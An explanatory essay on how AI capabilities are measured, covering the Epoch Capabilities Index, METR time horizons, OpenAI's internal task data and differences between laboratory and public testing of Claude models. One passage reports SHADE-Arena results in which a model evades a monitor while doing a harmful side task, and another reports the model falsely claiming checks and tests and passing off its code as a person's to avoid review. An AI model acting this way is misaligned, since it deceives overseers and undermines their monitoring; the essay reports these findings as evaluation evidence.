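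Ho and colleagues solve the problem with a formula from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch's single score for general capability:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. As *C* rises above *D*, the expected score climbs towards 100% but flattens out. The slope, *α*, determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. Increasing capability from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

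A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The data can't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is, so Epoch fixes both by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A made-up example shows how this can compare two models that never took the same test. Model A took only an easy test and scored 88%. Model B took only a hard test and scored 62%. Those two scores alone do not settle which model is better, because the hard test might be only a little harder or vastly harder. An older model that took both tests supplies the missing information. It scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a test:

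*C − D = (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score))*

Suppose both slopes are 0.1. (In practice the slopes also have to come from the data, which takes more models.) The older model is then 10 points above the easy test and 10 points below the hard one, so the tests are 20 points apart. If the easy test is at 130, the hard one is at 150. Model A is 20 points above the easy test, and Model B is 5 points above the hard one.

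| Model | Easy test (130) | Hard test (150) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 27% | 140 |
| Model A | 88% | *50% expected* | 150 |
| Model B | *92% expected* | 62% | 155 |

Model B ranks higher despite its lower score. The italicized figures are predictions that anyone can check by giving each model the other test.

Contamination in one model can reverse the order of two others. If the older model had seen some of the easy test's questions in training, and would otherwise have scored 60%, the real distance between the tests would be 14 points. That would put the hard test at 144 and Model B at 149, just behind Model A. Contamination in a single model matters less with 1,324 scores, because many models link each pair of tests, but contamination that affects most of the older models in the same way would not average out.

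The index has changed a little since the paper. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it now uses 41 benchmarks and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near the floor or ceiling contain little information. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch also switched to a Bayesian calculation to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. This calculation produces a range of plausible values for each model.

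A single score can hide differences that matter to a user. GPT-6 Astra has an overall ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 164, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports software engineering scores of 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable. A programmer choosing by the overall index would pick the model that scores lower on software engineering.

The distances between scores are also less reliable than their order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) compares ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The spacing comes from assumptions in the statistical model. Ho and colleagues' own checks support this criticism. When they replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, it fitted the scores about equally well.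 The two curves imply different distances for models near the top or bottom of a test, and the data don't show which is right. This matters little for ranking models, but it is a serious problem for measuring whether progress is speeding up.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's testing.) The AECI uses the same formula with different data, covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

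The extra benchmarks should make AECI more informative about Anthropic's own models, but outsiders can't inspect them or check how closely they resemble Anthropic's training tasks. Few models from other companies have been run on the internal tests, so few shared results connect the two halves of the data, as the older model does in the example. Anthropic therefore says that AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

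Anthropic also found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left the model's score quite uncertain. It considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. These weaknesses affect anything that relies on AECI, including the estimates of accelerating progress in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and comparisons with pretraining loss, which Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses as an alternative measure.

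### Common factors without a general ability

Krakauer points out that psychologists use *g* to mean either a statistical pattern or a real property of the mind that causes it. The pattern is well established, but the existence of the property has been disputed for more than a century. The same distinction applies to AI, where a strong common factor can arise in several ways without any general ability behind it.

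One explanation is overlap between tests, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson in 1916. If there were 100 small, unrelated skills, all equally important, and each test drew on 60 of them at random, any two tests would share about 36 skills, and their scores would have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first component would explain about 64% of the variance, nearly the same as in Ilić and Gignac's study, even though the example includes no general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes its own 75% result as strong evidence of a general factor, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing and that the field needs more varied ones.

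The passage of time can have a similar effect. Cars have become faster, safer and better heated since 1950, so a factor analysis of cars from every decade would find one strong factor, even though a good heater doesn't make a car go faster. Epoch gives the same warning about its correlations. Models released years apart rank in roughly the same order on almost any test, so a benchmark with scores from 2019 to 2025 tends to correlate more strongly with other benchmarks than a benchmark that covers only recent models does.

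Krakauer tried to address this by grouping the models by period. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. He suggests that the general factor was splitting into depth of search and breadth of recall. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the latest group contains only four models. With so few, the first component has to explain at least a third of the variance even if the tests have nothing in common.

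The correlations also depend on which systems are included. Ho and colleagues left out systems built around a single benchmark, and a program like AlphaGo could never get the four usable scores that Epoch requires. Almost everything in the table is a language model whose developer wanted it to be good at many things. Because these systems were already selected for breadth, adding a few hundred narrow ones would weaken the correlations.

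Burnham describes two possible worlds that differ in how developers raise benchmark scores but would produce about the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do a bit of everything.

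More training could produce a common factor in test scores whether or not models have one general capability. Ho and colleagues find that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. This may be because extra training on ordinary text makes a model better even at things nobody prepared it for, or because companies that can afford more computing can also afford more specialised data on every subject.

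Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a side effect. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although such training could still improve other abilities. He proposes testing this by finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor, though outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without seeing its training data.

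In the deep world, a rise in ECI is good evidence that models have improved at a task nobody has tested. In the contingent world, it is evidence of this only if some developer has worked on that task or a closely related one.

### Does the factor predict other tests?

A defender of the index could accept most of these objections and reply that a factor can be useful without being a cause. A credit score is useful to a bank if it predicts who will repay, even though it isn't a thing inside the borrower. Likewise, the general factor is useful if it predicts how a model will do on tests that weren't used to calculate it.

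Some of the evidence for a single general capability is weaker than it looks. Ho and colleagues report that their formula predicts 71% of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. But they used those same scores to estimate capabilities, so some agreement is guaranteed. They also report a figure of 86% in a table that covers both the ordinary fit and cross-validation, in which the formula predicts scores left out of the fit. It isn't clear which of the two the figure describes.

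*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* provides a better test. Its method used a new model's answers to only 16 questions to predict the model's results on 112 held-out tasks, with a mean error of under 7%. However, the paper's main item-response models use three hidden dimensions, so this is evidence that a few numbers summarise the results well, but not that a single number does.

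Ho and colleagues also used their capability scores to predict models' time horizons, a separate measure based on how long tasks take human experts. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation among models the researchers had set aside. The median for individual benchmarks was 62%. However, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

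Developers might also inflate the index by training for the benchmarks they advertise. To test this, Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading laboratories had publicly reported with estimates from benchmarks they hadn't. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on the paper's scale, or about eleven weeks of progress at the rate the paper estimates. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences that large. The comparison therefore shows little sign of serious inflation, although with only about ten benchmarks in each group, it could easily miss a moderate amount.

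All of this supports using the index to predict results on more tests of the same kind, but those tests are an unrepresentative sample of what people do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards maths and reasoning and falls far short of covering all economically useful work. Most of the benchmarks have answers or results that software can check quickly, and only one tests creative writing. When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random, the estimated rate of progress stayed fairly stable. A handful of tests therefore did not drive the result, but the random subsets all came from the same pool and would tend to share its bias.

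An ability that no benchmark covers cannot affect the index. Factor analysis also misses anything at which all the models are equally bad, because it uses only the differences between them. Storing new memories might be an example, since Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for it. If every model in Epoch's collection had scored zero on a test of this, the test would have added no variance to explain, and the general factor would have looked just as strong.

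## Does success on tests carry over to unfamiliar work?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. This is easier to interpret than an ECI score, because nobody can tell from an ECI of 166 whether a model could do an afternoon's work. In November 2026 the longest time horizons were about a working week.

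This figure comes mostly from software tasks that a computer can mark. The figure would be astonishing if it applied to work in general, but that depends on whether the same models do as well on work that is new to them or that nobody can mark quickly.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, ignoring failures. For example, if three engineers fix a program in 90, 120 and 160 minutes and a fourth gives up, the task's length is 120 minutes.

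METR then puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on every task in a larger set. Software scores each run as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the model takes. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, in which a model gets the score without doing the work, and correct the results.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

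*ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)*

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* determines how much each doubling of the task's length lowers the chance of success. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The left side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

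Suppose a made-up model has an *α* of 4.2 and a *β* of 0.6. Since 4.2/0.6 is 7, its horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. The curve predicts these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 23% |
| 34 hours 8 minutes | 8% |

A user who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time can rely on it only for tasks of up to about 26 minutes.

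The made-up model is similar to GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So knowing that a task took people about two hours was not enough to predict whether GPT-5 could do it reliably.

### What the hours mean

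METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that software can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when evaluators judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

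The human times are also for workers with little context. A two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, but someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) has 228 tasks, 31 of which take at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the next model, Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, with a wider interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

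The rate of growth is better supported than the lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect growth. The trend could be wrong if the error got worse with task length, for example because METR tended to recruit stronger people for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

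Time horizons grow at a similar rate on another set of tasks, though their lengths differ a lot. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, while *Time Horizon 1.1* reports 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models since 2023. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML, three times its horizon on METR's tasks. GPT-4 has a horizon of 24 minutes on WeirdML and about four minutes on METR's tasks.

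Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with METR's formula. It assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should take as much extra capability as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They replaced this straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the results, using the same curve for all 26 AI systems in the data. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 30-minute task was therefore barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one, but a 5-hour task was much harder than a 30-minute one. Their curve also predicted results that weren't used to fit it better than METR's line did.

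They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so models crossed the whole flat stretch in between, and part of that growth required little progress. Each later doubling, from one hour to many, probably represents more progress than an early one did.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives a reason not to treat length as the cause of a task's difficulty. Using a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles, it compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves rest on different assumptions about how models fail, yet they ranked the models almost identically. METR's curve describes the data well, but it does not provide a theory of difficulty that would also apply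 to, say, legal work.

### The November 2026 update

By the middle of 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. In June, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgment.

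The trend continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold per year. The doubling time is a little shorter than January's 4.3 months, but this isn't clear evidence of acceleration, because METR's previous change of tasks shortened the estimate from 165 days to 131 without any change in the models' abilities. Most of the human times in the new suite are also estimates, so "a week" is often someone's judgment of how long the task would take.

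Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use. The researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

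METR's ratings suggest improvement, with Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the models were "clearly below the bar". This seems slightly inconsistent with none of the designs being useful, unless the bar was lower than what METR would run. The test is also demanding, since many competent engineers could not design an evaluation that METR would want.

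METR had seen a similar contrast within a single model. In June, Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR later called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but limited that judgment to performance "on verifiable tasks".

A verifiable task is one whose result software can check automatically and quickly. Developers now do much of their training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works well for programming and maths, because a computer can run the program or check the answer millions of times. It works much less well for choosing a research direction, where the result may take a year to arrive and people may still disagree about it.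 Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but gives this difference in how well training works as a reason to doubt that the acceleration extends to tasks that are harder to verify.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for a lasting gap is thin. METR has too few judgment tasks to establish a trend. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects such work to remain hard to quantify.

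### Research judgment with and without feedback

The gap may also depend on whether a model gets feedback while it works, as well as in training. METR called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up mainly because of its strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with information from Anthropic. The task, which METR had also given to Opus 5.5, is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. This AI research requires deciding what to try next, but a participant can run an experiment, see that an idea failed, and try something else.

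Designing an evaluation is different because the model has to anticipate what METR's researchers will find useful. Automatic scoring can't measure that, or the quality of a philosophical argument. "AI lacks judgment" may therefore be too broad a summary of METR's findings.

These tasks can't isolate the effect of feedback, though, because they also differ in who sets the goal. In a speedrun, the model is given the goal, but when it designs an evaluation, it has to decide what is worth measuring. A cleaner test would give a model the same research question twice, with and without the chance to run experiments, and compare its choices with experts' choices each time.

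### Problems with no published answer

Some of the success on verifiable tasks might still come from practice on very similar ones. Testing models on questions whose answers nobody has published makes this less likely. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) does this with research-level problems in theoretical physics. Agents have the tools that a physicist would normally have, and a program marks only their final answers. The researchers kept problems that agents found easy, to measure how agents do on realistic physics rather than only on problems they fail.

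A model that gets such a problem right can't have memorised the answer, though it may well have practised the methods, as physicists do. The larger limitation is that a correct final answer doesn't show that the argument behind it was sound. The First Proof challenge in mathematics, which also uses unpublished research problems, avoids this by having people assess the proofs. *PHYRD* (2026) likewise examines derivations in physics. It has 63 problems that involve reproducing published results and 43 that involve working out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. The second group is better evidence of transfer, because repeating the published derivation isn't enough to solve those problems. The remaining failures include missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of the theory, as well as slips in algebra.

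Famous open problems in mathematics are an even better test of novelty, because many good mathematicians have already tried the obvious approaches. Obscure problems are weaker evidence, since a company could advertise solutions to a few that nobody had seriously attempted.

A solution to a famous mathematical problem shows that a system can do original work of the highest standard, but readers can't tell how often the system fails unless the developer also publishes the unsuccessful attempts. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, so a system can discard thousands of bad ideas without a person having to review them. And mathematicians have usually already decided which problems are worth solving.

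### Private and public benchmarks

Most evidence about AI is less clean than this because it comes from benchmarks that developers know well. *How to game the METR plot* objects that just 14 prompts dominated discussion of AI in 2025, and that the topics of METR's tasks are public. A laboratory could train a model on similar tasks, perhaps unintentionally, and lengthen its time horizon without improving it as much on other work.

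Comparing open models, whose weights can be downloaded, with closed ones gives some idea of how common this is. In 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on nine public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions outsiders can't normally see. Each gap is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and the open model DeepSeek R1 passed several of its scores on 20 January 2025, a gap of about 4.3 months.

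Open models are about five months behind on public tests but about nine months behind on private ones. If the public tests measured their ability accurately, the two gaps should be similar. The difference suggests contamination, or that their developers tuned them for the public tests.

The gap has other possible causes. People who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host open models to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some of the private tests were also not completely private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and ARC-AGI's questions pass through closed developers' servers during testing. Both would help the closed models and exaggerate the gap. The two groups of benchmarks also cover somewhat different subjects.

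The four months are an estimate of how much more public benchmarks inflate the scores of open models than those of closed models. Even if contamination and tuning explain the whole difference, this comparison can't measure how much they inflate closed models' scores, because the gap would stay the same if both groups benefited equally from seeing public questions.

### Assignments from real employees

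The most direct check is to give models real work and see whether they finish it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still judged which ideas and results to pursue. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed up with measurements of agents on its own researchers' assignments. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human intervention:

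| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents improved rapidly, but they still failed at more than half of the assignments in the shorter band. Fitting METR's curve to the two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These estimates are rough, because two points are the minimum needed to fit such a curve. They imply a doubling time of about five months, and an October horizon nearly 20 times shorter than the working-week horizon that METR reports.

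Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap. At a success rate of 80%, he puts the horizon for real work at 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. But he had to infer METR horizons for these models from their ECI scores. The 80% level is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. If one request in six is impossible or too vague to fulfill, even a perfect agent succeeds only 83% of the time. Naam is probably right about the direction of the gap, but the exact ratios shouldn't carry much weight.

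Some of the gap may come from how OpenAI counts success, since an employee can step in for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. How easily the work can be checked does not fully explain the gap either. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write the code that runs finished models for users, even though software can test much of that code automatically. Perhaps this code is difficult to write because it has to fit into a large existing system, with requirements that employees know but nobody has written down. METR deliberately leaves this kind of context out of its tasks.

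A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can do programming and machine-learning tasks that are new to it, if the problem is fully stated and the answer can be checked. It is also useful evidence about everyday research programming, if one divides the hours by about 20 for now. There is much less evidence about work that depends on judgment and gets little quick feedback, such as deciding which projects are worth starting. Models did worse than people in METR's few tests of judgment, and a longer horizon is weak evidence that they will soon catch up.

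## How do tests inside a laboratory differ from tests of a public release?

A model's score depends partly on who tests it and which version of it they test. On 9 June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered a model of this class too disruptive to give to more than a handful of organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

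Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable has extra classifiers, programs that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request in the app, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. The API refuses flagged requests by default. The same question can therefore get the full model's answer, a weaker model's answer or no answer, depending on which model and interface the tester uses.

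| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Writing working attacks on Firefox | 88.4% | Not reported | 8.8% |

The Firefox test gives a model known crashes in the browser and asks it to turn one into an attack that reads a secret file, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. Anthropic gives no Fable score for this test, but says Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers fire so consistently. In another test of attack-writing, the classifiers flagged 407 of Fable's 410 attempts. Someone who tested only the public product would therefore measure the model's bug-fixing to within half a point but underestimate its ability to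 attack Firefox by a factor of about ten.

Terminal-Bench is in between. The classifiers interrupted 20.9% of Fable's attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of each one. If the uninterrupted attempts scored as well as Mythos 5 did on average, the interrupted ones must have scored about 70%:

*(0.791 × 88) + (0.209 × 70) ≈ 84*

This is well below the 82.7% that Opus 4.8 scored on its own. Perhaps the classifiers tend to fire on the harder tasks, or taking over half-finished work is harder than starting from scratch. Some of the difference may also be chance.

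### What Anthropic could test before the release

Anthropic released a finished product to the public on 9 June, after testing snapshots from several points in training. To study whether the model could help with biological and chemical weapons, it used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the usual refusals. Anthropic did not directly compare this snapshot with the final Mythos 5, though it expects the two to have broadly similar abilities in this area. Some of the most important findings in the system card are therefore about a model slightly different from the one the public can use.

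A laboratory can also work harder to elicit a model's capabilities. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a second, monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded with the standard prompt when the monitor could read its reasoning. An automated search then found an addition to the prompt that raised the model's success rate to 9.2%, mostly by stopping it from mentioning the side task. Further training on successful examples from a different test helped less. A patient outsider might have found the same addition, but further training requires access to the weights.

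Anthropic's broadest evidence came from its researchers and engineers, who used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work. The company concluded, mainly from this experience, that the model was not close to replacing them. In one case, the model reported a software release as healthy without checking properly. In another, it said it had tested some work from end to end when it hadn't. It also once tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. Most benchmarks would miss failures like these because they score only the final result.

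These cases are still anecdotes chosen by the developer, and they don't show how often such things happen. The developer also chooses different cases for different documents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement from two major upgrades later, mostly describes successes from the testing period, such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Someone who read only the announcement would get a much more favourable picture of work with these models than someone who read the June system card.

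### A system card as evidence

The June card is over 300 pages long and more candid about unfavourable results than one might expect at a product launch. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, when both had tools. Mythos 5 also failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system that Mythos Preview had completed in three of ten attempts. Some of the scores came from other organisations. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran a physics benchmark, and the software company Cursor ran a coding benchmark.

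The card is less helpful for learning what the public version can do. Only four of the 26 rows in its capabilities summary table give scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. None of the four covers biology or cybersecurity, where the two should differ most. On a hard set of biological data problems, for example, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. A Fable user might get either result or something in between.

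Outsiders also can't reproduce some of the scores. Without tools, the model takes longer than the public API's one-hour limit to answer some questions in Humanity's Last Exam. One test of long documents exceeds the API's limit of a million tokens. These scores may be accurate, but the model ran under conditions that aren't available to customers.

A more instructive problem was a bug in one of Anthropic's private tests, in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster. Earlier runs had used whatever processor happened to be available, and this affected the measured speed. Anthropic fixed the processor and ran the test again:

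| Model | Published speed-up | Speed-up in the June re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 34.8× | 50.7× |
| Mythos Preview | 42.4× | 60.8× |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 32.6× |
| Mythos 5 | – | 69.6× |

Comparing Mythos 5's new result with Mythos Preview's published one would have shown an apparent improvement of 64%, but with the re-run result it is 14%. The error had made the older models look worse than they were, so it did not favor the laboratory at the time, but it would have exaggerated later progress. Only the laboratory could run the test, so nobody outside it could have found the error.

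The re-run also shows the difference between performance and capability. Opus 4.8 did much worse on average than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements and treated the result as good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so the average alone would have made it look less capable than it was.

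A system card is also better evidence of how a model scored than of whether it is safe to release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees the scores rise, and then decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold without having said which scores would count. He agrees with the company's decision about biological weapons but disagrees with the one about automated AI research. His complaint seems fair. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the experts needed for new kinds of biological weapon, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

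A marketing page deserves more caution than a card. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows 76.3% on a cybersecurity test in the Fable 5.2 column, with a label beside the figure attributing it to Mythos 5.2. This is accurate, but a hurried reader would credit Fable with an ability that its safeguards mostly withhold. The same row gives 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the comparison means little because, according to a footnote, each laboratory's score comes from different tasks. To Anthropic's credit, the table also shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beating Fable 5.2 on business workflows.

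### Why the scores differ

Several differences between the two settings can affect a score, and they don't all favour the laboratory.

| Difference | Usual effect on the laboratory's score, relative to an outsider's |
|---|---|
| Model version | Higher if the laboratory shows off a larger or specially tuned version, lower if it tests an early checkpoint |
| Computing per question | Higher |
| Scaffold and scoring | Usually a little higher, but unpredictable |
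| Refusals | Higher, mostly in cybersecurity and biology |
| Choice of results to publish | Higher |
| Contamination after release | Lower, because it inflates later public scores |
| Awareness of testing, or deliberate underperformance | Unclear, because both settings are affected |

**Model version and computing.** The best-known case of a gap between laboratory and public results is OpenAI's o3 model. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, while other models had solved less than 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, measured about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing. OpenAI had also tested o3 on 180 problems, and Epoch on a different set of 290.

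An OpenAI employee replied that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower figure, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing power. The announcement was therefore not false, but its headline number came from a setup that customers never got.

The results on ARC-AGI, Chollet's test with coloured grids, are easier to interpret because the ARC Prize Foundation tested both versions itself on puzzles it keeps private:

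| Version of o3 | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| December 2024 preview, with 172 times the computing | 87.5% |
| December 2024 preview | 75.7% |
| April 2025 release, medium setting | 53% |
| April 2025 release, low setting | 41% |

Different testers can't explain this drop. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and other products, and that every setting on sale used less computing power. The preview had also trained on ARC-AGI's public practice puzzles. The preview's two scores were real evidence of what OpenAI could build in 2024, but a poor guide to what a subscriber would be using in 2025.

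Laboratories now label their versions more clearly, but they still usually advertise results at high computing budgets. Most of the scores on the Fable 5.2 page come from each model's highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an independent test of the shipped product at that setting, with its safeguards on. Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models on the company's intelligence index, but an average task took 44 minutes, longer than most users would wait for an answer, and cost $26.54, the most of any model in the comparison. At that price, running 228 tasks six times each, as METR does, would cost about $36,000, which many academics could not afford.

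How much the extra computing helps depends on the test. On BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts from the web, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% in June when one copy worked alone and 93.3% when several worked together. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 98.3% at the lowest effort setting that Anthropic reported and 99.8% at the higher ones. An outsider who could pay for only the smaller amount of computing would have scored the model about 5 points lower on BrowseComp but only 1.5 points lower on the Olympiad.

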